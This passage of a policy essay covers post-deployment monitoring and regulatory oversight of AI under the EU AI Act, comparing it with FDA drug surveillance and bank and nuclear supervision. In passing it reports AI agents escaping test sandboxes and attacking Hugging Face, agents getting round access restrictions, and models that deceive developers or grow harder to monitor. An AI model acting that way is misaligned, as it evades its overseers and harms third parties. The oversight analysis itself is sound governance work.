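| Share of events reported | Average reports before and after | Alarm level | False alarms | Doubling caught in a given month | Average wait for the alarm |
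|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 and 20 | 17 | 3 per cent of months | 78 per cent | 1.3 months |
| Half | 5 and 10 | 10 | 3 per cent of months | 54 per cent | 1.8 months |
| A tenth | 1 and 2 | 4 | 2 per cent of months | 14 per cent | 7 months |

Lowering the last alarm to 3 reports would catch the doubling in 32 per cent of months but raise false alarms to 8 per cent. The regulator could also add up ten months of reports to bring the chance of catching it back to 78 per cent, but by then the developer might have replaced the model.

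The calculation assumes that people keep reporting the same share of events. But a newspaper story about a chatbot can double the number of reports even if the chatbot hasn't changed, and users who get no reply may stop reporting. A provider that checks a random sample of conversations each month avoids this problem, because it knows what share it has checked. Random samples rarely contain very rare events, so the provider also needs software that screens all conversations. That software will miss any problem it wasn't designed to detect.

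### Article 72 step by step

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do this kind of monitoring. The consolidated text is on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for companies.

The provider must first set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The monitoring system must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" for as long as the AI system is in use, so the provider can't just wait for complaints. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its AI system interacts with others. This analysis could help with cases like the German fuel prices, in which each algorithm worked as designed.

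Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system in their work, hold much of the data. Under Article 72, they "may" provide data, but Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Neither article gives the provider a general right to a customer's records. The provider of the ranking software would need to know which applicants the employers eventually hired, and would probably have to secure that information through its contracts. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data at all, so providers have less information about some uses where a mistake can deprive a person of their freedom.

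The provider uses the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy, human oversight and risk management. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to search the monitoring data for risks that it missed in its original assessment. In the example, the provider would add the penalty for career gaps to its list of risks, correct the scoring and test the software again.

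All of this must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation that authorities can request. The original *Article 72* required the Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template and a list of what every plan must include. The Commission had not done so when lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. It must now issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the postponed rules for Annex III systems take effect. Before the amendment, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) observed that little was known about the plan beyond its scope and some general recommendations.

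The change gives providers useful flexibility, since a sensible plan for recruitment software would be very different from one for an exam-marking system. But providers can depart from guidance, so an authority that receives a weak plan will have to rely on the general wording of Article 72. Three months is also a short time for a provider to renegotiate data-sharing with hundreds of customers.

Manufacturers of medical devices and certain other products already monitor them under EU safety law. They may add the AI requirements to their existing plans instead of writing a separate one, if the protection is equivalent. Banks and insurers have the same option for systems such as credit scoring. Digital Policy Alert dates the monitoring duty for AI in some regulated products to August 2026, although the main high-risk rules for those products don't apply until August 2028.

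### Monitoring general-purpose models

Article 72 doesn't cover general-purpose models. The detailed monitoring rules for those with systemic risk are in the Code of Practice's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation untrue. Monitoring after release can then check for those conditions. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. If amateurs later post on a forum about successful attacks using the model, the developer has to reconsider.

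The Code lists methods that signatories should take into account. They include:

- user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws
- searches of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model
- privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs
- records of users who break the terms of use
- monitoring of a model's hidden chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem.

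Only the developer can do the last of these for a closed model, because outsiders can't see the text. A signatory that sells its own chatbot or agent must also monitor the model as part of that product.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Signatories can normally delay publication of findings by at most 30 business days. They don't have to provide this access if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

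Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a set period or when more people get access. If monitoring undermines the original explanation, they must carry out a new assessment and update their report to the AI Office. Signatories with the most capable models must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will replace the current one within a month, or the current model again qualifies as similarly safe or safer. If signatories deliberately change a model in a way that requires a new assessment, they must finish that assessment before putting the changed model on the market. If a model's risk is no longer acceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary.

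These commitments demand more than a duty to report accidents, but the methods are only examples, and the Code calls for "appropriate" monitoring without setting a minimum. One company might screen every conversation while another reads a few forums each week, and both could claim to comply. Monitoring under this measure also starts only when a model goes on the market, so it would not have covered the unreleased research model that OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face breach. The lighter tests, however, apply throughout a model's life.

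### Who holds the data

Even a conscientious developer sees only part of what happens to its model after deployment. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about deployed models into three kinds.

| Kind of data | Examples | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Number of users; use by industry and region; time out of service | Model hosts, the companies whose computers run the model |
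| Application use | What people ask for; which tools the application can use; chat logs | Application developers |
| Impacts and incidents | Misuse; injuries and financial losses; effects on employment | No single company; outside observers often know more |

OpenAI has the first two kinds for ChatGPT because it develops the model, hosts it and provides the application. In other arrangements, different companies fill these roles. Duolingo built a language-learning application on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo receives its learners' data and OpenAI processes their requests. Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed, on its cloud servers.

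Stein and colleagues argue that the data are most useful when combined. For example, usage figures might show that many large employers screen CVs with the same model, and separate research might show that the model favours certain names. Together, these findings would mean that one flaw could shut the same people out of jobs across a whole industry, which no employer could discover from its own records.

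According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track whether a medical AI product's performance drifts over time, while the hospitals that adopt it check whether it is safe in their clinical work. The paper warns that keeping data in separate organisations may limit monitoring across them. For example, a developer could see that its software now gives longer answers, but not that doctors had started to miss warnings buried in them.

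Privacy is the most obvious obstacle to sharing. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and removing a name doesn't help much if the conversation itself identifies the person. Researchers can ask users to donate their chat logs, but Stein and colleagues point out that people who knowingly share their conversations are not a typical sample. Automated analysis that produces only totals is less intrusive, and many providers already screen conversations automatically for misuse.

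Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Figures on which industries use a model could show competitors where to find customers. Stein and colleagues suggest following Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. An AI regulator could likewise receive totals without publishing each company's figures. But if the regulator keeps everything secret, outsiders can't check whether it is putting commercial interests ahead of safety.

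Open-weight models are harder to monitor. If a company rents cloud servers to run one, the cloud provider at least knows who the customer is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes cloud computing as a significant point of visibility for this reason. When thousands of people run the model on their own computers, there is no central record of use, so a regulator has to look for traces such as AI-generated malware or images.

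The number of accounts closed for misuse can mislead in the same way as the number of incident reports. Stein and colleagues warn that reporting this number may give companies a reason to detect less misuse. A regulator could reduce this effect by also asking what share of conversations the company screened and how often its software missed known examples of misuse.

### Does the Act rely too much on reports before release?

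Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act largely relies on reporting before a product goes on the market. An authority may therefore receive information that was accurate at the time but is little help in judging how an AI agent behaves a year later, with new tools and in a new setting. They would prefer regulators to have ongoing information about how agents behave in practice.

The criticism is too strong if taken literally. Article 72 applies throughout a system's life, and the Act requires providers to report serious incidents after release. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves list extensive powers to investigate products already in use. The criticism is more convincing if it refers to the information an authority receives without specifically requesting it.

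| Information after release | Does the authority receive it automatically? |
|---|---|
| Data on high-risk systems under Article 72 | Only if the provider finds that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Serious incidents | Yes, if they meet the legal definition |
| Updated reports on models under the Code | Yes, at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
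| The monitoring data behind those reports | Generally only what the company includes in the report |

Stein and colleagues cite Article 72 as an example of mandatory reporting, but it requires the provider to collect and analyse data without requiring it to send the data to anyone. An authority could request the plan and see that a provider intended to check for discrimination every month, without learning the results. The provider of the ranking software could find a worrying trend, decide it wasn't serious enough to count as a risk, and not report it.

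The Code's updates address part of the criticism for models. Gardhouse and colleagues reply that periodic reports may still not be enough to monitor agents, and six months is a long interval when a developer can give an agent new permissions within hours. Many agents also fall outside Article 72 because they have no high-risk use. For example, an agent that writes software is not normally high-risk, even if it also edits other people's websites.

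A modest improvement would be to require providers to send the authority a short summary of their monitoring results every few months, including what they looked for but did not find. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already collect under the Act. This would help officials notice problems that involve several companies, but it would also require people to review all the information.

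### How the FDA watches medicines

The FDA has built a system, Sentinel, that looks for harm from drugs without waiting for reports. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor who treats one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. In 2007 Congress required the FDA to set up an active surveillance system covering 100 million patients (Sentinel Initiative, *An Assessment of the Sentinel System*, 2023).

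The result, Sentinel, relies mainly on health insurance claims, which record prescriptions, doctors' visits and hospital stays. Insurers and other partners keep their own data in a common format, so the FDA doesn't collect the records in one place. Sentinel's operations centre sends a program to the partners, who run it on their own computers and return only summary results, which the centre combines. *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries* used this method in Sentinel's pilot phase to study prescriptions, with data from 15 partners.

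According to a Sentinel Initiative presentation, 128.7 million people currently contribute new data to the system. The presentation also explains that when the FDA has a serious safety concern about a drug, it first checks whether Sentinel's data can answer the question. If they can, Sentinel does the analysis, and if not, the FDA can require the company to run a study.

From 2016 to 2023, the FDA used the system to evaluate 170 safety concerns, according to a conference poster from the Sentinel Initiative (2024). Seventy-five of the assessments contributed to regulatory decisions, including changes to drug labels for 12 of the concerns. Assessments that find no problem can also be useful, so the number of label changes is only a partial measure of the work's value.

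However, Sentinel's data are often inadequate. The FDA judged the system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns (about 60 per cent) between 2016 and 2021, according to a review by Maro and colleagues cited in a Sentinel System (2024) presentation. An insurance claim may show that a patient went to hospital with liver problems but not include the blood tests, or it may omit that the patient smokes. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes plans to add electronic health records, which contain more of this detail.

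The FDA still needs ordinary reports, partly because it usually uses Sentinel to investigate concerns that somebody has already raised. Reports can point to a possible problem, and the agency can then use Sentinel to check whether that problem is more common among people who took the drug. In March 2026 the FDA began to merge its reports on drugs, vaccines and several other products into one platform, which Fiscus's *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (2026) describes.

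### A Sentinel for AI

An AI regulator could use Sentinel's design. It would write a question as a program, send it to every large model host, and receive only totals. The program might count how often agents kept trying to reach a website after being refused access, broken down by model version. The hosts would keep the conversations, which would reduce privacy and trade-secret problems. They would first have to agree on a common format for their logs, as Sentinel's partners did for medical claims.

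Unlike health insurers, which don't make the drugs they provide data about, an AI host is often also the developer under examination. A developer could run the regulator's program on incomplete logs or define "refused access" so that the count came out low. To check for this, the regulator could run some sessions of its own with known behaviour and see whether they appeared in the totals.

AI logs would also have different weaknesses from insurance claims. A claim contains little about a patient's condition but often records the harm, because the hospital bills for treating it. An AI log can contain every word of a conversation and every command an agent gave, but it usually ends before any harm occurs. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing letter, the log contains the letter but doesn't show that a pensioner lost her savings. The Singapore Consensus identifies this gap between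 usage data and real effects as one of the main challenges in tracking how people use AI.

A Sentinel for AI would therefore work best for behaviour that the logs record, such as an agent getting round its restrictions. To study fraud or effects on mental health, the regulator would have to link the logs to other records. Medical researchers have a smaller version of this problem. Insurance data often miss deaths and their causes, so researchers have planned to link Sentinel's databases to the National Death Index. Linking people's private conversations to their hospital or police records would be much more intrusive, and a regulator might reasonably rely on surveys and volunteers instead.

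## Looking inside the developer: information requests, inspections and supervisors

Some decisions never appear in a developer's logs, such as a manager's choice to release a model before the safety team has finished testing it. Regulators can learn little about these decisions from log totals, even if the totals are complete and honest, so they have to look inside the company.

### Five ways to look inside

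Requesting documents, such as test results, risk assessments or internal messages, takes the least staff time. One official can question thirty companies in a week, but the answers contain only information that someone wrote down and that officials knew to ask for.

Interviews reveal more, because an engineer can explain why her team dropped a test or mention that a colleague objected. She may say less if her employer's lawyer is present. Officials can also evaluate the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's results, though this shows only the model's capabilities and not how the company uses it.

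Inspectors check whether the company's practice matches its paperwork. If a safety plan requires two people to approve any new permission for an agent, an inspector can look through last month's records to see whether two people approved each one. Supervisors stationed at the company can do this every day, but they are the most expensive of the three options, and after a few years there they may start to see things as the company does.

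The table shows which of these methods the EU's AI Office can use. The information about powers over AI systems comes from Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary.

| Method | What it can miss | Power over providers of general-purpose models | Power over AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document request | Anything unwritten or unasked for | Yes, Article 91 | Yes |
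| Interview | What staff are afraid to say | Not in Articles 91 or 92 | Yes, during an inspection |
| Model evaluation | How the company uses the model | Yes, Article 92 | Article 92 covers the underlying model |
| Inspection of premises | What happens between visits | Not in Articles 91 or 92 | Yes |
| Stationed staff | What colleagues hide from them | No | No |

### What Articles 91 and 92 allow

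*Article 91* of the EU AI Act, in the official text as of 27 July 2026, lets the European Commission request the documents that a model provider has to keep under the Act, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Office can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

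Requiring officials to state a purpose protects companies from open-ended searches of their files, but it also makes exploratory inquiries harder. A bank supervisor can ask to see something because it looks odd, whereas the AI Office has to connect its request to a duty in the Act.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this to check compliance only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, and in that case it need not request documents first. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send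 requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code.

The Act left the details to the Commission, which settled them in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it.

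The version that customers use has safeguards, so an evaluator who asks it for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards blocked the request. The developer's researchers can remove the safeguards to find out, and the regulation lets the Commission do the same.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. A developer that could read the test questions in its logs might train its next model on them or learn which subjects worry the Office. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security procedures. When the Commission assesses their independence, it looks at shared ownership, staff or money, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

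The AI Office has strong powers over the model and weaker ones over the company. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention interviews or visits, although Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. That right may come from the rules on AI systems. A developer's own chatbot is an AI system, so officials could probably question the people who run it and learn something about the underlying model. A model that a developer uses only in its own research would be harder to reach, for the reasons Kwon and Casper gave.

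### The first requests, August 2026

Until August 2026, the EU could get information and access to models only if the developer agreed. Earlier that year, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the reason was short notice. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic also offered ENISA access to Mythos, and in the same article quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that information requests and access to models would "become mandatory" in August.

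The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which may explain the mistake.

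Model providers that received these letters had to answer them and could be fined for ignoring them, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information". There is only one kind of request under Article 91, and the provider "shall supply" the information. In EU competition law, by contrast, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. To force an answer, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar two-step arrangement for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

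One of the two subjects of the requests was safety and security. The Commission asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how outside evaluators test the models, and how providers monitor them after release. The Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, in *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies asked about safety. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their duties under Article 55.

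The other set was about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Borak and The Star both give "more than 30" as the number of all recipients, in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the total is a little uncertain.

The two sets differ in how easily officials can check the answers. Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a summary. But if a developer writes that its model weights are secure, the AI Office has to believe it, find a knowledgeable employee who disagrees, or inspect the security itself.

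The Office sent formal letters with its copyright questions to companies that had stayed away from informal talks, which also suggests that it prefers to try talks first. The European Commission calls these talks, known as technical compliance dialogues, "a first tool of choice". This approach rewards cooperation, but outsiders can't easily assess the Office's judgement because the talks are private.

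### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Officials had already been in touch with both companies about the summer's hacking incidents. On 31 July, one official said the companies had told the Commission privately before going public and would supply more information, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. He left open whether the Commission would follow up "more formally".

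Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October and listed incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and some professional model-testing organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she confirmed an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic a few days later, at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also described the EU as investigating the two companies.

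"Investigation" is an imprecise word here, because the October reports describe only information-gathering. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can use its powers to gather information before it opens the formal proceedings that can end in a fine. Kleine Zeitung called the information requests a first step towards possible investigations. Punto Informatico lists the subjects as safety, external evaluation and monitoring, which were also the subjects in August, so it may have been describing the same letters.

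A Commission official told reporters something new about the Act's exemption for testing. He said the Commission won't apply the rules while a developer tests a model, but the Act applies if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is close to the broader reading that would have made OpenAI's breach reportable. It is only the Commission's opinion, and Punto Informatico suggests it could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

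In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents, where the EU had been affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Unlike the other questions, this one concerns a future weakness. If developers can no longer follow what their models are doing, one of the main monitoring methods in the Code of Practice will stop working, and documentation could not replace it.

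Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Office to go further. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, withdrawal from the market and fines. It also asked for the capacity to verify companies' claims about their compute and test results, because the heaviest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

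Some independent testing has taken place. In September, TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was testing two of the most capable models. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and its tests don't appear to be an Article 92 evaluation.

Three months after its first letters, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. It may have been right to start gently, and careful answers take time. But we should expect oversight by correspondence to move at roughly this speed, even when companies cooperate.

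### The case for supervisors

Wills would give officials a standing relationship with the developer, so they wouldn't have to start from nothing after each incident. Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could request more information about anything that worried them and observe internal meetings.

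Supervisors might do little with their discretion at first. Wills expects them to start by spreading good practices between developers, for instance by telling a company that its competitors test agents on computers with no internet connection. They would use their stronger powers, up to withdrawing permission, only if they found serious risks. He sees this as an advantage while many of the worst risks are still speculative, because the government can learn about them and be ready to act without imposing rules that turn out to be wrong.

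Discretion also gives companies a reason to be open, because supervisors can go easier on a developer that volunteers bad news and look more closely at one that hides it. This works only if supervisors do treat disclosure leniently and occasionally catch developers that hide problems.

Some supporters of the idea argue that supervision of AI should also be dedicated and continuous. Dedicated supervisors work on one company, so they learn its systems, its habits and who really makes the decisions. Continuous supervision means frequent reports, regular meetings, unscheduled questions and occasional deeper examinations of particular subjects.

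They give several reasons. A company can prepare for a standard form or an annual visit, but not for an unexpected question. Frontier developers are complicated, and a newcomer would need months to understand one. Conditions can also change quickly, particularly when a developer uses a new model in its own research. Such supervision is expensive, so it exists mainly in banking and nuclear power, where accidents do great damage and there are few companies or sites to watch. Frontier AI also has only a handful of leading developers.

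**Illustration 7.** Suppose a developer gives an agent unsafe permissions for a limited time and then corrects the mistake, leaving nothing for an inspector to find afterwards. Inspectors visit at regular intervals, but the developer doesn't know the dates. If the problem lasts L days, visits are D days apart, and L is at most D, the chance that a visit coincides with the problem is L/D. The table also shows what happens if an inspector who is present notices the problem only half the time.

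| Time between visits | 30-day problem, always noticed | 30-day problem, noticed half the time | 3-day problem, always noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 8 per cent | 4 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 91 days | 33 per cent | 16 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 30 days | 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 7 days | 100 per cent | 95 per cent | 43 per cent |

Annual inspections would miss nearly all such problems. Weekly visits would catch the long ones but still miss more than half of those that last three days, about the length of the attack on Hugging Face. These results depend mostly on the assumption that the problems leave no trace. If the developer has to keep complete logs, an inspector can find out in December what happened in March. A record-keeping rule might therefore achieve more than doubling the number of visits would, and it would cost much less.

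### How supervisors work in large banks

Bank supervision has the longest record. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They spent most of their time reading. Large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their businesses and risks, many of which they already produce for their own managers. Supervisors also meet regularly with staff, from directors to specialists, and ask, for example, how they became comfortable with a particular decision.

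On top of this routine, examiners study selected subjects in depth. They might sample loans to check whether the bank's ratings of the borrowers are reasonable. They also run horizontal examinations of the same subject at several banks at once. These became more important after the 2008 financial crisis, which showed that supervisors had watched individual banks closely but paid too little attention to how trouble could spread between them. An AI supervisor would need something similar to examine how agents from different companies interact.

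Supervisors mostly check whether a bank manages its risks properly rather than managing the risks themselves. If they find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to fix by an agreed date. They also give the bank a confidential rating, and a poor one can stop it from merging or entering a new line of business. In 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. This addressed a common complaint from banks that supervisors were judging them on their paperwork.

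The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, is the standard warning about the limits of this method. Supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses and had discretion to act on them. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the problems were as the bank grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found.

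AI supervisors lack an equivalent of the agreed measures of capital and liquidity, and the long history of failures, that bank supervisors can draw on. They can check whether a developer follows its safety plan, but nobody yet knows whether a developer that follows a good plan is safe. This favors flexible supervision over detailed rules, which would need the same missing knowledge, but it is also a reason to expect less from supervision in AI than in banking.

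### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and extended the practice to all plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A site normally has at least two inspectors. They have offices at the plant, live nearby, and can go almost anywhere on site without an escort. On a typical day, a resident inspector visits the control room, attends the morning planning meeting, watches a test of a pump or generator, and reads the list of faults that workers have reported. Inspectors move to another site after seven years at most. Specialist teams from the regional office handle work that needs more expertise.

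Resident inspectors are useful because they notice problems, such as a fault that workers keep reporting but nobody repairs. They don't run the plant or approve each decision, and the operator remains responsible for safety.

Resident inspectors don't notice everything. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded in 2004 that the regulator should have identified or prevented the corrosion but had collected inaccurate and incomplete information. The inspectors had known of some of the signs but had not realised what they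 meant.

Physical presence probably matters less for AI than for nuclear power, because an inspector can read code and logs from anywhere but has to be on site to see a damp patch under a pipe. British bank supervisors generally don't work from the banks' offices. The best reason to put AI supervisors in the developer's building is security, because they could examine the weights there without taking a copy away. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, which would combine this advantage with the power to stop a release.

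### Arbitrary power, secrecy and leaks

The discretion that makes supervision useful also makes it easy to abuse. An official who can delay a release without citing a broken rule might do so because the company criticised the government, or because a colleague used to work for a competitor. A developer may also comply with an unreasonable request because it has to keep dealing with the same supervisor, so a right of appeal can go unused for years.

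A legislature can reduce this risk by giving officials more discretion to ask questions than to delay or restrict models. Officials could be free to ask about anything related to catastrophic risk, because an unnecessary question only takes up some of a company's staff time. To delay or restrict a model, they would have to give written reasons that a court or an independent panel could review quickly. Horizontal examinations also help, because a supervisor who treats one company differently has to explain why to colleagues who visited the others.

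Secrecy is harder to fix, because companies speak more freely if supervisors keep what they hear confidential, but the public then can't tell whether the supervisors are doing their job. Most people learned of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings only after it had failed. If an AI supervisor had privately warned a developer three times about its sandbox, other developers would want to know, as would the companies whose servers an escaped agent might attack. Publishing the warnings once the developer has corrected the problem would serve them reasonably well, and would also expose supervisors who gave the same warning year after year. Supervision can also make regulatory capture more likely, because so much of it happens in private between people who know each other.

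What supervisors learn could also leak. An agency with inside information on every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. In 2025, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had been reading its staff's emails, including sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been inside since 2023 and had access to about 150,000 messages. The breach also damaged supervision, because JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly responded by sending the agency less information electronically.

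Stolen model weights would be worse than stolen emails, because a thief could use them immediately. Officials should therefore leave weights on the developer's systems and hold as little other confidential information as they can. The EU's power to switch off logging stops the developer from reading the evaluators' tests, but it also makes the weights harder to protect, because the logs might reveal a thief using an evaluator's stolen password. The logs could instead go to a third party that shows them to neither side unless something goes wrong.

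Supervisors also depend on the people they supervise for information. A developer has far more staff than any team of officials, and it decides which of its thousands of documents to summarise. Employees who want to hide something can discuss it in person without writing it down. The Commission's whistleblower tool, which lets AI workers alert it confidentially, should help, since one message from an employee could tell officials which document to ask for.

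### What inspections achieve

Researchers have measured the effects of inspection and supervision in several other industries. Three studies are particularly useful because chance, or something close to it, determined who got more oversight. Otherwise, inspections can look as if they cause accidents, because regulators usually visit the worst companies most often.

California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of injuries was 26 per cent lower. The researchers found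 no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or made companies more likely to fail. They estimated that an average inspection saved about $355,000 in injury claims and lost work over five years.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment on 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants, chosen at random, received extra inspections, which roughly doubled how often they were visited. The regulator did not choose which plants in this group got the extra visits. Compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly.

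The researchers traced this disappointing result to poor targeting. When inspectors chose for themselves, they went to the plants they suspected most. Half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The factor of three depends on the model's assumptions, but the basic finding is persuasive. Officials had useful knowledge about the plants, which went unused when visits were assigned at random.

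The evidence on banking comes from 1983, when the federal agency that supervised savings and loan associations (which took deposits and mostly lent for housing) moved its regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Only 11 of the 48 supervisory staff moved with it, and the number of examinations in the region fell by about a third over the next two years, although the rules stayed the same. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, 2021) compared institutions in that region with others whose supervisors had not moved. Those with less supervision made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. An oil-price collapse hit the region in 1986, so some of the failures would have happened anyway.

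### What carries over to a handful of developers

The savings and loan study offers the closest parallel to frontier AI. Savings and loans were complicated, their risks were hard for outsiders to see, and their owners could profit from a gamble without bearing the worst losses, because the government insured the deposits. An AI developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for has a similar incentive. The study suggests that such companies change their behavior when supervisors disappear, even if every rule stays in place. It provides less evidence about whether adding supervisors would work equally well in an industry that has never had any.

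The California result probably applies only partly to AI. A safety inspector who sees an unguarded saw knows that it is dangerous and how to fix it. AI inspectors could do comparable work on the ordinary parts of a developer's security, such as who can access the model's weights, whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, and whether anyone reads the alarms at weekends. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began with a flaw in a sandbox and went on over a weekend. But there is no comparable known fix for a model that deceives its developer.

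Gujarat's inspectors had to choose among hundreds of plants. Supervisors responsible for five AI developers could visit them all, so they would use their discretion to choose what to examine within each company. Gujarat's inspectors could use past readings to decide where to look. AI supervisors would have to rely on incident reports, monitoring data and employees, so supervision can't replace the reporting duties. A few random checks would still be worth keeping to find problems the regulator doesn't expect.

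None of the studies measured a very rare disaster, and AI supervisors would find it difficult to prove that they had prevented one.

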